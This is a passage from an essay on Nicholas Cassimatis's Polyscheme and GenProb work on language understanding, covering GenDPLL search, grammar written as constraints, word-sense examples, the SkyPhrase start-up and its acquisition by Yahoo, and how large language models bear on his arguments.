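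Standard solvers of this kind work on a fixed set of objects. Murugesan and Cassimatis therefore used an extended version of the problem, GenSAT, which allows new objects, and an algorithm for it called GenDPLL. The algorithm is a form of branch and bound:

1. It assumes a truth value for an undecided proposition.
2. It works out the consequences, creating an object only when a rule calls for one, and then applies the other rules to that object.
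3. If it finds a contradiction, or if the cost reaches that of the best complete solution so far, it abandons the branch and tries another value.
4. If it completes a cheaper solution, it keeps that one as the new standard of comparison.

The third step lets the search handle infinitely many possible parses. In the rule for X above, the expansion into a has a cost of 0.29 and the expansion into Y Z has a cost of 1.39. Suppose that Y can lead back to X, so the grammar could repeat this loop forever, and that the search has already found a complete parse with a cost of 5. Each pass through the loop adds at least 1.39 to the cost. Three passes add at least 4.16 and four add at least 5.55, so the search can discard every parse with four or more passes without building them.

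Murugesan and Cassimatis called theories with this property increasing cost models. They mistakenly defined these as theories in which new constraints lead only to models "of lower cost", but correctly explained that more branches make a parse tree less probable and therefore more costly. Strictly, further expansion cannot lower the cost but may leave it unchanged, because a rule with a probability of 1 has zero cost.

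That exception matters for loops. Murugesan and Cassimatis conceded that a pair of rules such as X1 → X11 and X11 → X1 can make a parse tree endlessly deep. If both rules have a probability of 1, each trip round the loop adds no cost, so the search never reaches its limit. Such a pair can never produce a word, so checking the grammar beforehand could remove it. If either rule has a probability below 1, every trip adds at least a fixed amount and the search eventually reaches the limit. However, a complete parse is needed to set that limit, so when the grammar cannot produce a given string of words, rising cost alone would not end the search.

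Murugesan and Cassimatis reported a proof that GenDPLL finds the finite, relevant part of a solution for increasing cost models. They referred readers to a companion paper, *Inference with Relational Theories over Infinite Domains*. According to *Nicholas L. Cassimatis*, dblp's list of his publications, that paper is by Cassimatis, Murugesan and Perrin Bignoli and appeared at the 2009 FLAIRS conference.

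Even when branch and bound is certain to finish, it can take exponentially long in the worst case, whereas specialised PCFG parsers need time roughly proportional to the cube of the sentence's length. Murugesan and Cassimatis gave no running times for GenDPLL on sentences. In slides from 2011, Caneba, who worked on a later parser, described the earlier Polyscheme parser as heavily dependent on search and reported large speed gains.

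Researchers have since found other ways to handle unlisted objects. In *Open-Universe Weighted Model Counting*, Belle (2017) named language understanding as one area that needs such methods. He showed that for rules about all objects, a system can reason correctly about an infinite world by adding a few stand-ins to the objects it knows by name. Suppose we know that everyone other than Jane smokes, that everyone is friends with everyone, and that friends of smokers smoke. Jane must then smoke too. A program that considers only Jane cannot conclude this because it has no smoker to reason from, but adding one invented person fixes the problem. The system never needs more stand-ins than there are variables in the longest rule.

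Belle's result does not cover rules like "every mammal has a mother", which require a new object each time they apply. GenProb was meant for such rules, so the two approaches solve different parts of the problem.

In 2025, Ge, Juba and Nilsson extended Belle's approach in *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes*. To limit running time, they restricted the number of variables in a rule and the complexity of its formulas. For any fixed limits on these, running time grows only as a power of the problem's size, even with infinitely many objects. Their method gives bounds on probabilities, such as "at least 75%", but a parser needs the single best structure.

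Problems whose only solutions are infinite also remained difficult for general-purpose solvers that do not use probabilities. *Experiments on Infinite Model Finding in SMT Solving* (2023) reports that leading solvers for logic combined with arithmetic failed on even very small and simple examples. *Towards Learning Infinite SMT Models* (Janota, Piotrowski and Chvalovský, 2025) proposed that a solver learn such solutions as it runs, as functions made of straight-line pieces. GenDPLL looks only for the part of a solution that bears on the question, so it does not need a complete infinite one. This is reasonable for language, since a listener who hears about one mammal does not have to think about all its ancestors.

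### A grammar written as constraints

Many assumptions are implicit in the notation of a PCFG, such as that words have an order and that every phrase belongs somewhere in the tree. Murugesan and Cassimatis had to state them explicitly because they aren't built into a general reasoner.

| Constraint | How GenProb expresses it | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The first part starts when the phrase starts, each later part follows directly on the one before, and the last ends when the phrase ends | "Dog the" as a noun phrase |
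| At most one parent | If something is part of two phrases, they must be the same phrase | A word that belongs to two separate branches of the tree |
| At least one parent | Mandatory causation, with the larger phrase as the cause of its parts | A phrase with no connection to the rest of the sentence |
| One expansion | The alternatives in a causal conditional exclude each other | An X that is both the word a and the pair Y Z |
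| One starting point | A phrase of type "sentence" covers the whole input | A parse that leaves out the last few words |
| Every phrase ends in words | An extra proposition, AtleastOneEffect, must be true of each phrase | A verb phrase that never becomes a verb |

As in the 2004 parser, each word is an event with a category and a time. The grammar rules go from a phrase to its parts, but the system works from the parts to the phrase. When a determiner comes directly before a noun, the system posits a noun phrase to explain them, just as it posits a plane to explain a blip.

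Mandatory causation is the best evidence here that grammar and world knowledge can share the same machinery, because one principle both explains blips and keeps stray phrases out of a parse. The last constraint in the table, that phrases can't remain empty, has no such counterpart. GenProb requires effects to have causes but doesn't require causes to have effects, so Murugesan and Cassimatis added a special proposition to enforce this constraint. Even then, a tree may not end in words if the grammar contains a loop like the one between X1 and X11.

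The one-parent rule also fits poorly with physical objects and with the earlier parser. A finger is part of both a hand and a body, so the rule works only if "part" means "immediate part". In the 2004 parse of "The dog John bought bit him", one noun phrase is both the subject of "bit" and the object of "bought". It therefore belongs to both the sentence and the relative clause inside it, which the rule would forbid. Basic PCFGs cannot give one phrase two roles. Murugesan and Cassimatis planned to add richer grammars such as HPSG.

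### The bug that needs a battery

To illustrate the benefit of a common language, Murugesan and Cassimatis used the sentence "The bug needs a battery". WordNet, a large electronic dictionary, gives "bug" three broad senses as a noun and two as a verb. They wrote these senses as the alternatives in one causal conditional, with each sense's frequency as its probability, but gave no numbers. The frequencies below are invented but follow the order Murugesan and Cassimatis took from WordNet.

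| Sense of "bug" | Invented frequency | Cost | Result in this sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect | 0.50 | 0.69 | Contradiction: an insect is organic |
| System error | 0.25 | 1.39 | Contradiction: an error is abstract |
| Listening device | 0.12 | 2.12 | Consistent |
| To annoy | 0.08 | 2.53 | Ungrammatical: the sentence needs a noun here |
| To eavesdrop | 0.05 | 3.00 | Ungrammatical for the same reason |

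Without further information, the system chooses the insect sense, which has the lowest cost. Background knowledge, expressed as logical conditionals, then rules that sense out. Nothing organic is inorganic, and only inorganic things need batteries, so an insect cannot need one, which contradicts the sentence. A system error is abstract, and therefore neither physical nor inorganic, so it cannot need a battery either. Only the listening device remains, although its initial probability was just 0.12.

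The rule about batteries is too strict. It makes "My grandfather needs a battery" contradictory, because grandfathers are organic, even if he wants the battery for his hearing aid. GenProb can express a softer rule. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an organic or abstract thing needs a battery 1% of the time and a listening device 90% of the time. The insect then scores 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.005 and the device 0.12 × 0.90 = 0.108, so the device is still more than 20 times as likely, and the sentence about the grandfather is unusual but not contradictory. GenProb can represent this knowledge but doesn't provide it, so someone has to supply the numbers for batteries and for everything else people talk about. Cassimatis had called this the profusion problem.

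The example also falls short of the 2008 argument. "The bug needs a battery" has the same grammatical structure whichever noun sense is correct, so world knowledge selects a meaning without changing the parse. The earlier sentence about the astronomer with a telescope would have been a better test, because world knowledge is needed to determine what a phrase attaches to. Murugesan's doctoral thesis at RPI, *A framework for representing and jointly reasoning over linguistic and non-linguistic knowledge* (2009), is about combining the two kinds of knowledge.

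### Interpretation as the best explanation

The computational linguist Jerry Hobbs treated the understanding of a sentence as one large inference before Cassimatis and his students did. He had worked since at least 1993 on interpretation as abduction, which is reasoning from observations to their best explanation. In the year of Cassimatis's first parser, Hobbs (2004) extended this idea to a substantial grammar of English in *Discourse and Inference*.

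Hobbs, too, began with physical objects. People rarely wonder why two things are next to each other, but they do when they see a chair on a table. Readers likewise have to explain why two words are adjacent. For "turpentine jar", the explanation comes from what the reader knows about turpentine and jars. For "men work", the verb provides the relation, which is that the men are the ones working. On this view, syntax is a set of restrictions on which explanations a reader may give.

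World knowledge can also determine how words group together. Hobbs compared "Cancer Research Institute" with "Stanford Research Institute", whose words group differently even though no rule of grammar distinguishes them. In the first, "cancer" goes with "research", and the institute is for cancer research. In the second, "research" goes with "institute", and "Stanford" identifies which research institute it is.

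Hobbs drew heavily on HPSG, as Murugesan and Cassimatis did in 2006. He covered far more of English than their published examples, including reflexive pronouns, comparatives and conjunctions, and he rejected the autonomy of syntax as firmly as Cassimatis rejected modularity. But Cassimatis's group went further towards a single vocabulary for language and the world. The GenProb grammar uses predicates for occurring, starting, ending and being a part, which apply equally well to a plane crossing a radar screen, whereas Hobbs's central predicate, Syn, only relates strings of words to their meanings.

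More recent work casts doubt on whether a single vocabulary is necessary. In *Towards General Natural Language Understanding with Probabilistic Worldbuilding*, Saparov and Mitchell (2021) built a system that also reads by abduction, and they cite Hobbs for the view that abduction may be enough. The system keeps a theory, a set of logical statements it treats as true, and revises it to explain each sentence. Its assumptions favour explanations that reuse existing statements. For example, the second statement it draws for a theory has only about a 9% chance of being new rather than a repeat of the first.

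Unlike GenProb, the system has separate modules for language and reasoning. The language module turns a sentence into a short list of its most probable meanings, and the reasoning module looks for a theory that would explain them. The reasoning module also makes some decisions that look linguistic. For "Alex wrote a book", the language module outputs only that someone named Alex wrote a book, and the reasoning module determines which Alex it was. Polyscheme would have treated this as an identity proposition.

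For "The bug needs a battery", the parser in this design would propose several meanings, and the reasoner would reject the one in which the bug is an insect. The design would fail if the parser's list left out the correct meaning, a risk that a fully joint search avoids. Saparov and Mitchell treated each sentence as independent, so they left pronouns that refer to earlier sentences for later work. They tested their system on two sets of questions about short passages, one of which they wrote themselves to be closer to real language. The system outperformed the systems they compared it with on both sets, without any training examples from either.

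## SkyPhrase, Yahoo and the commercial use of the work

GenProb could use facts about bugs and batteries to interpret a sentence only if someone had written those facts down. A company can keep the number of facts manageable by limiting what its users ask about. Cassimatis founded such a company, SkyPhrase, in 2011 with two of his RPI students, according to Daily Research News Online's *Yahoo! Buys NLP Expert SkyPhrase* (2013) and Business Insider's *Yahoo Bought A Company That Lets You Talk To Computers*.

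Part of the money came from Breakout Labs, a programme of Peter Thiel's foundation that supports early-stage research companies. VentureBeat reported a grant of $350,000 to SkyPhrase and another start-up, Stealth Biosciences, but did not make clear whether they shared this sum or each received it. SkyPhrase planned to spend its funds on software that would turn ordinary questions into a form a company's databases could use, according to Fierce Biotech's *Thiel's Breakout Labs awards new grants to biotech startups*.

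### Questions about tweets, web traffic and football

SkyPhrase's software searched Gmail and Twitter. Business Insider gave the example query "tweets from jillianiles with pictures", which has the same ambiguity as the sentences about telescopes because "with pictures" could describe the tweets or the person. To answer it, a system has to attach "with pictures" to "tweets", use the fact that tweets can include pictures, and convert the result into a search that Twitter's data can support.

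A second product answered questions about web traffic. According to Usability Geek, website owners connected their Google Analytics accounts and could then ask, for example, how many visitors came from each search engine.

The third covered American football statistics, mainly for people who play fantasy football, a game in which participants pick real players and score points from their performances. In a review from October 2013, Fantasy Sandbox's *Profile* (2013), a blogger asked which players had "the most yards this season against the Dallas Cowboys". The answer depends on several kinds of knowledge:

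- "Against the Dallas Cowboys" limits which games count.
- "This season" depends on the date of the question.
- "Yards", with nothing to qualify it, means yards gained by running plus yards gained by catching passes.
- "Most" requires the system to add up each player's total and sort the list.

SkyPhrase returned a list of players with the two kinds of yardage correctly added. The blogger liked the results but found the service slow and had to choose between several search boxes. SkyPhrase also had no statistics for linemen or defensive backs.

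In 2006, Cassimatis had used questions about football schedules as an example of how hard it is to restrict a subject. SkyPhrase still restricted the subject. This was a sensible way to build a product, but it avoided the profusion problem rather than solving it.

SkyPhrase planned to cover more subjects by having other people add them. In a blog post quoted in TechRadar's *Yahoo reaches for SkyPhrase in a natural language processing purchase*, the company promised that developers "with little knowledge of linguistics or artificial intelligence" could build language interfaces to their own data.

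### What the parser took from Polyscheme

The fullest public description of the software is in a doctoral thesis by Perrin Bignoli, one of Cassimatis's students at RPI, who also wrote SkyPhrase's tutorial. Bignoli (2013), in *Human-Level Natural Language Understanding*, explained that a general parser worked together with a model that a developer wrote for each subject. The model had three parts:

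- an ontology, or hierarchy of categories, in which a man is a kind of person and a telescope is a kind of tool;
- a lexicon, which linked words to categories, so that "see", "saw" and "seeing" all indicated an event of seeing;
- patterned constructions, which specified how words combine and what the combination means.

For "I saw the man with a telescope", the developer had to supply constructions for both readings, and the parser used statistics to choose between them. The parser produced a structured record, which for "Chinese restaurants in Troy" identified a plural thing of type Restaurant located in Troy, New York. A separate program then acted on the record, for example by opening a page on a restaurant website or querying a sports database. That program also handled context, so if someone asked "How many people visited my site?" and then typed "Last month", it could treat the second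 entry as a shortened version of a new question.

Bignoli wrote that Polyscheme research on time and identity had inspired some of the parser's algorithms and representations. He could not say which ones because the technology was proprietary.

His own research on identity, in the same thesis, at least shows the kind of idea involved. It changes how a weighted solver like the one behind GenProb counts evidence. In one example, a man plays Russian roulette with a gun that may contain blanks, and there are two bangs, one of which is the echo of the other. Assuming the man is dead carries a penalty of 3, and assuming he is alive carries a penalty of 2 for each shot. A standard solver counts both bangs and concludes that he is dead, since 3 is less than 4. Bignoli's solver counts the two bangs as one event, which lowers the penalty for assuming he is alive to 2, so it concludes that he is alive.

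With this correction, the total cost can fall partway through a search, when two events turn out to be the same, so the solver can't safely abandon a branch just because its cost is high. GenDPLL relied on abandoning such branches to avoid endless parses. Bignoli instead had his solver decide questions of identity first, which made it faster on 12 of the 15 slowest problems he tested.

SkyPhrase's design departed from Polyscheme on the two points that matter most for Cassimatis's theory. It was only a parser, because a system built just for language could run much more efficiently than a general reasoner. It also kept most knowledge of the world out of the parse. In Bignoli's account of the Polyscheme parser, knowing that the speaker has no telescope makes one reading of a sentence less likely during parsing. In SkyPhrase, a separate program applied such knowledge to the parser's output.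 Bignoli nevertheless wrote that SkyPhrase handled everything from parts of speech to pragmatics in "one unified inference process", which is hard to reconcile with his own description.

### How well it worked

Bignoli compared SkyPhrase with Apple's Siri, Google's search engine and Wolfram Alpha, which computes answers to questions. He counted a response as correct if it was reasonable.

| Queries | SkyPhrase | Siri | Google | Wolfram Alpha |
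|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 about restaurants | 96% | 46% | 28% | 25% |
| 677 about sports, under 8 words | 95% | Not tested | Not tested | 37% |
| 273 about sports, 8 words or more | 84% | Not tested | Not tested | 13% |

Wolfram Alpha timed out on 39 of the restaurant queries. Even if it had answered all of those correctly, it would have scored only 40%.

These large differences support the claim that a hand-written model of a narrow subject could beat the general services of 2013 at answering questions about it. They don't support Bignoli's broader conclusion that SkyPhrase was closer to human-level language than any other system. The other services had to handle every subject, and some of their failures may have come from missing data rather than misunderstanding. Many of the sports queries were very similar, and some were just a player's name. In describing the tests, Bignoli doesn't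 say whether the people who wrote the SkyPhrase models had already seen the queries. He was also not a neutral judge, since he had written the company's tutorial and was a student of its founder.

The tests also do not show whether Polyscheme's ideas about identity and time made the difference. To find out, Bignoli would have had to compare SkyPhrase with a conventional parser that used the same ontology, lexicon and database.

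### At Yahoo

Yahoo bought SkyPhrase for an undisclosed sum, as The Next Web's *Yahoo acquires natural language search specialist SkyPhrase* (2013) reported on 2 December 2013. The team of four joined Yahoo Labs in New York. Yahoo did not announce a plan for the technology, but journalists expected it to help with fantasy sports, where Yahoo already had a large business. ETCentric's *Yahoo Picks Up Natural Language Processing Startup SkyPhrase* (2013) described one obvious use as alerting users when a chosen player scored a touchdown. It is unclear whether Yahoo put SkyPhrase's parser into its fantasy sports products.

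Patents give a better idea of what Cassimatis worked on next. Patent Leaderboard, a site that compiles patent records, lists seven in his name, all on language processing and granted between 2014 and 2021. His co-inventors were Jonathan Scally, Richard Caneba and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu. Yahoo filed the application *Hybrid Grammatical and Ungrammatical Parsing* (Govindarajulu, Cassimatis and Scally, 2018) in August 2016, and three of the seven patents have the same title. Two others cover assigning a query to the right subject area.

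The hybrid parser continued SkyPhrase's approach. A developer still wrote an ontology and a grammar for each subject, and the application refers to the 2014 patent by Cassimatis, Caneba and Scally for one way to build such a model. The new problem was that people type messages like "yes please! paris OMG rooms and boston dorms!", which no reasonable grammar would cover. The system handled them in stages:

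1. A strict parser applies the grammar. It connects "boston" with "dorms", but "OMG" prevents it from connecting "paris" with "rooms".
2. The system checks how much of the message the parser managed to use. If the share is high enough, it stops there.
3. Otherwise it looks for gaps in the result. Here the rooms have no location.
4. It fills each gap with an unused item of the right type. "Paris" is a location that the parser has not used, so the rooms must be in Paris.

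If several items fit, the system can choose the one it has used least or the one nearest to its expected grammatical position.

The application does not mention Polyscheme. Its matching of a gap with a known item resembles how the 2004 parser found the determiner of "dog", but slot filling by type is a common technique, so the resemblance is not evidence of a technical link. For the strict parser, the inventors suggested CYK, a standard special-purpose algorithm of the kind that Murugesan and Cassimatis had tried to replace with general inference in 2009.

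### The argument against learning

SkyPhrase and the hybrid parser both depended on people to write the models. Bignoli hoped to automate some of this work, but thought an exact algorithm for learning everything a SkyPhrase model could express would probably take too much computation.

Cassimatis had argued more generally in 2006 that existing learning techniques were too narrow for computers to learn the knowledge and methods that nobody had time to write by hand, because most of the techniques were built around one formalism. For example, a program that learns by adjusting the connections in a neural network has to reason with a neural network, even if the problem requires another method. Bignoli added in 2013 that more data and computing power alone were unlikely to fix the weaknesses of statistical language systems. By 2016 the objection had become practical, with Govindarajulu and colleagues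 complaining that machine learning required a large data science team and a large set of past queries for each new subject.

Large language models have since undercut all three objections. Developers train one neural network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and then train it further to follow instructions. The resulting model can answer questions on subjects for which nobody has collected past queries. Bignoli's prediction was wrong about the direction of the field, though it may still hold for the older methods he examined, such as Markov models and PCFGs, since the later progress also needed a new network design.

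In one respect, language models confirm what Cassimatis, Murugesan and Bugajska argued in 2008, that a system should treat grammar, meaning and context together. A language model can use the meanings of words without first completing a parse. When it processes "I saw an astronomer with a telescope", the same network carries information about both English syntax and astronomers. It can also interpret "Last month" as a follow-up question without a separate program for context. This is closer to the joint treatment Cassimatis wanted than his company's software was.

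Language models contradict his view that researchers had to design the substrate. Nobody gives them a specialist for time, a rule about identity or a principle that every effect has a cause. Models trained only on text also learned grammar without first learning to track balls that pass behind screens. Training may still produce something like a substrate inside the network, with a few general abilities that serve many subjects. The 2006 hypothesis was about which abilities are sufficient, so it could be true even if the abilities are learned. Researchers would have to examine how the network produces its answers to find out whether it has such a substrate, because good performance on language tasks cannot settle the question.

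Cassimatis was right that a neural network remains a neural network, but this limited such systems less than he expected because a network can learn to write programs. Given the question about the Dallas Cowboys and a description of a football database, a language model can write the database query and leave the adding and sorting to the database. For other problems, it can use a constraint solver or a proof checker. The whole system can therefore use many formalisms even though its learning method has only one. These tools usually return finished results, so they work much like the sealed modules that Cassimatis criticised when he designed Polyscheme. The model can change course after each result, which provides some of the flexibility he wanted, but it normally can't intervene while a tool is running.

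Google Analytics, for which SkyPhrase built one of its products, now has its own assistant for answering questions, called Ask Advisor. Google gives "How is my website doing?" as an example question. It doesn't mention visitors, sales or a time period, so the assistant has to select the relevant figures. A SkyPhrase developer would have had to anticipate such a question and decide in advance what it meant.

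None of this shows how people understand language. Language models do support one part of Cassimatis's position, arguably more strongly than his own parsers did. They acquire grammar through a learning mechanism that isn't specific to language, since engineers use similar networks for images and sound. But large models train on trillions of words, far more than any child hears, so they don't answer Chomsky's argument for innate grammar.

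A common design also does not imply common circuits, since a trained network could reserve some of its connections for grammar, as the brain appears to reserve some of its tissue. The division of labour that Casto and colleagues propose for the brain is more like SkyPhrase's split between a parser and a separate program that acts on the parser's output than like Polyscheme or a language model.
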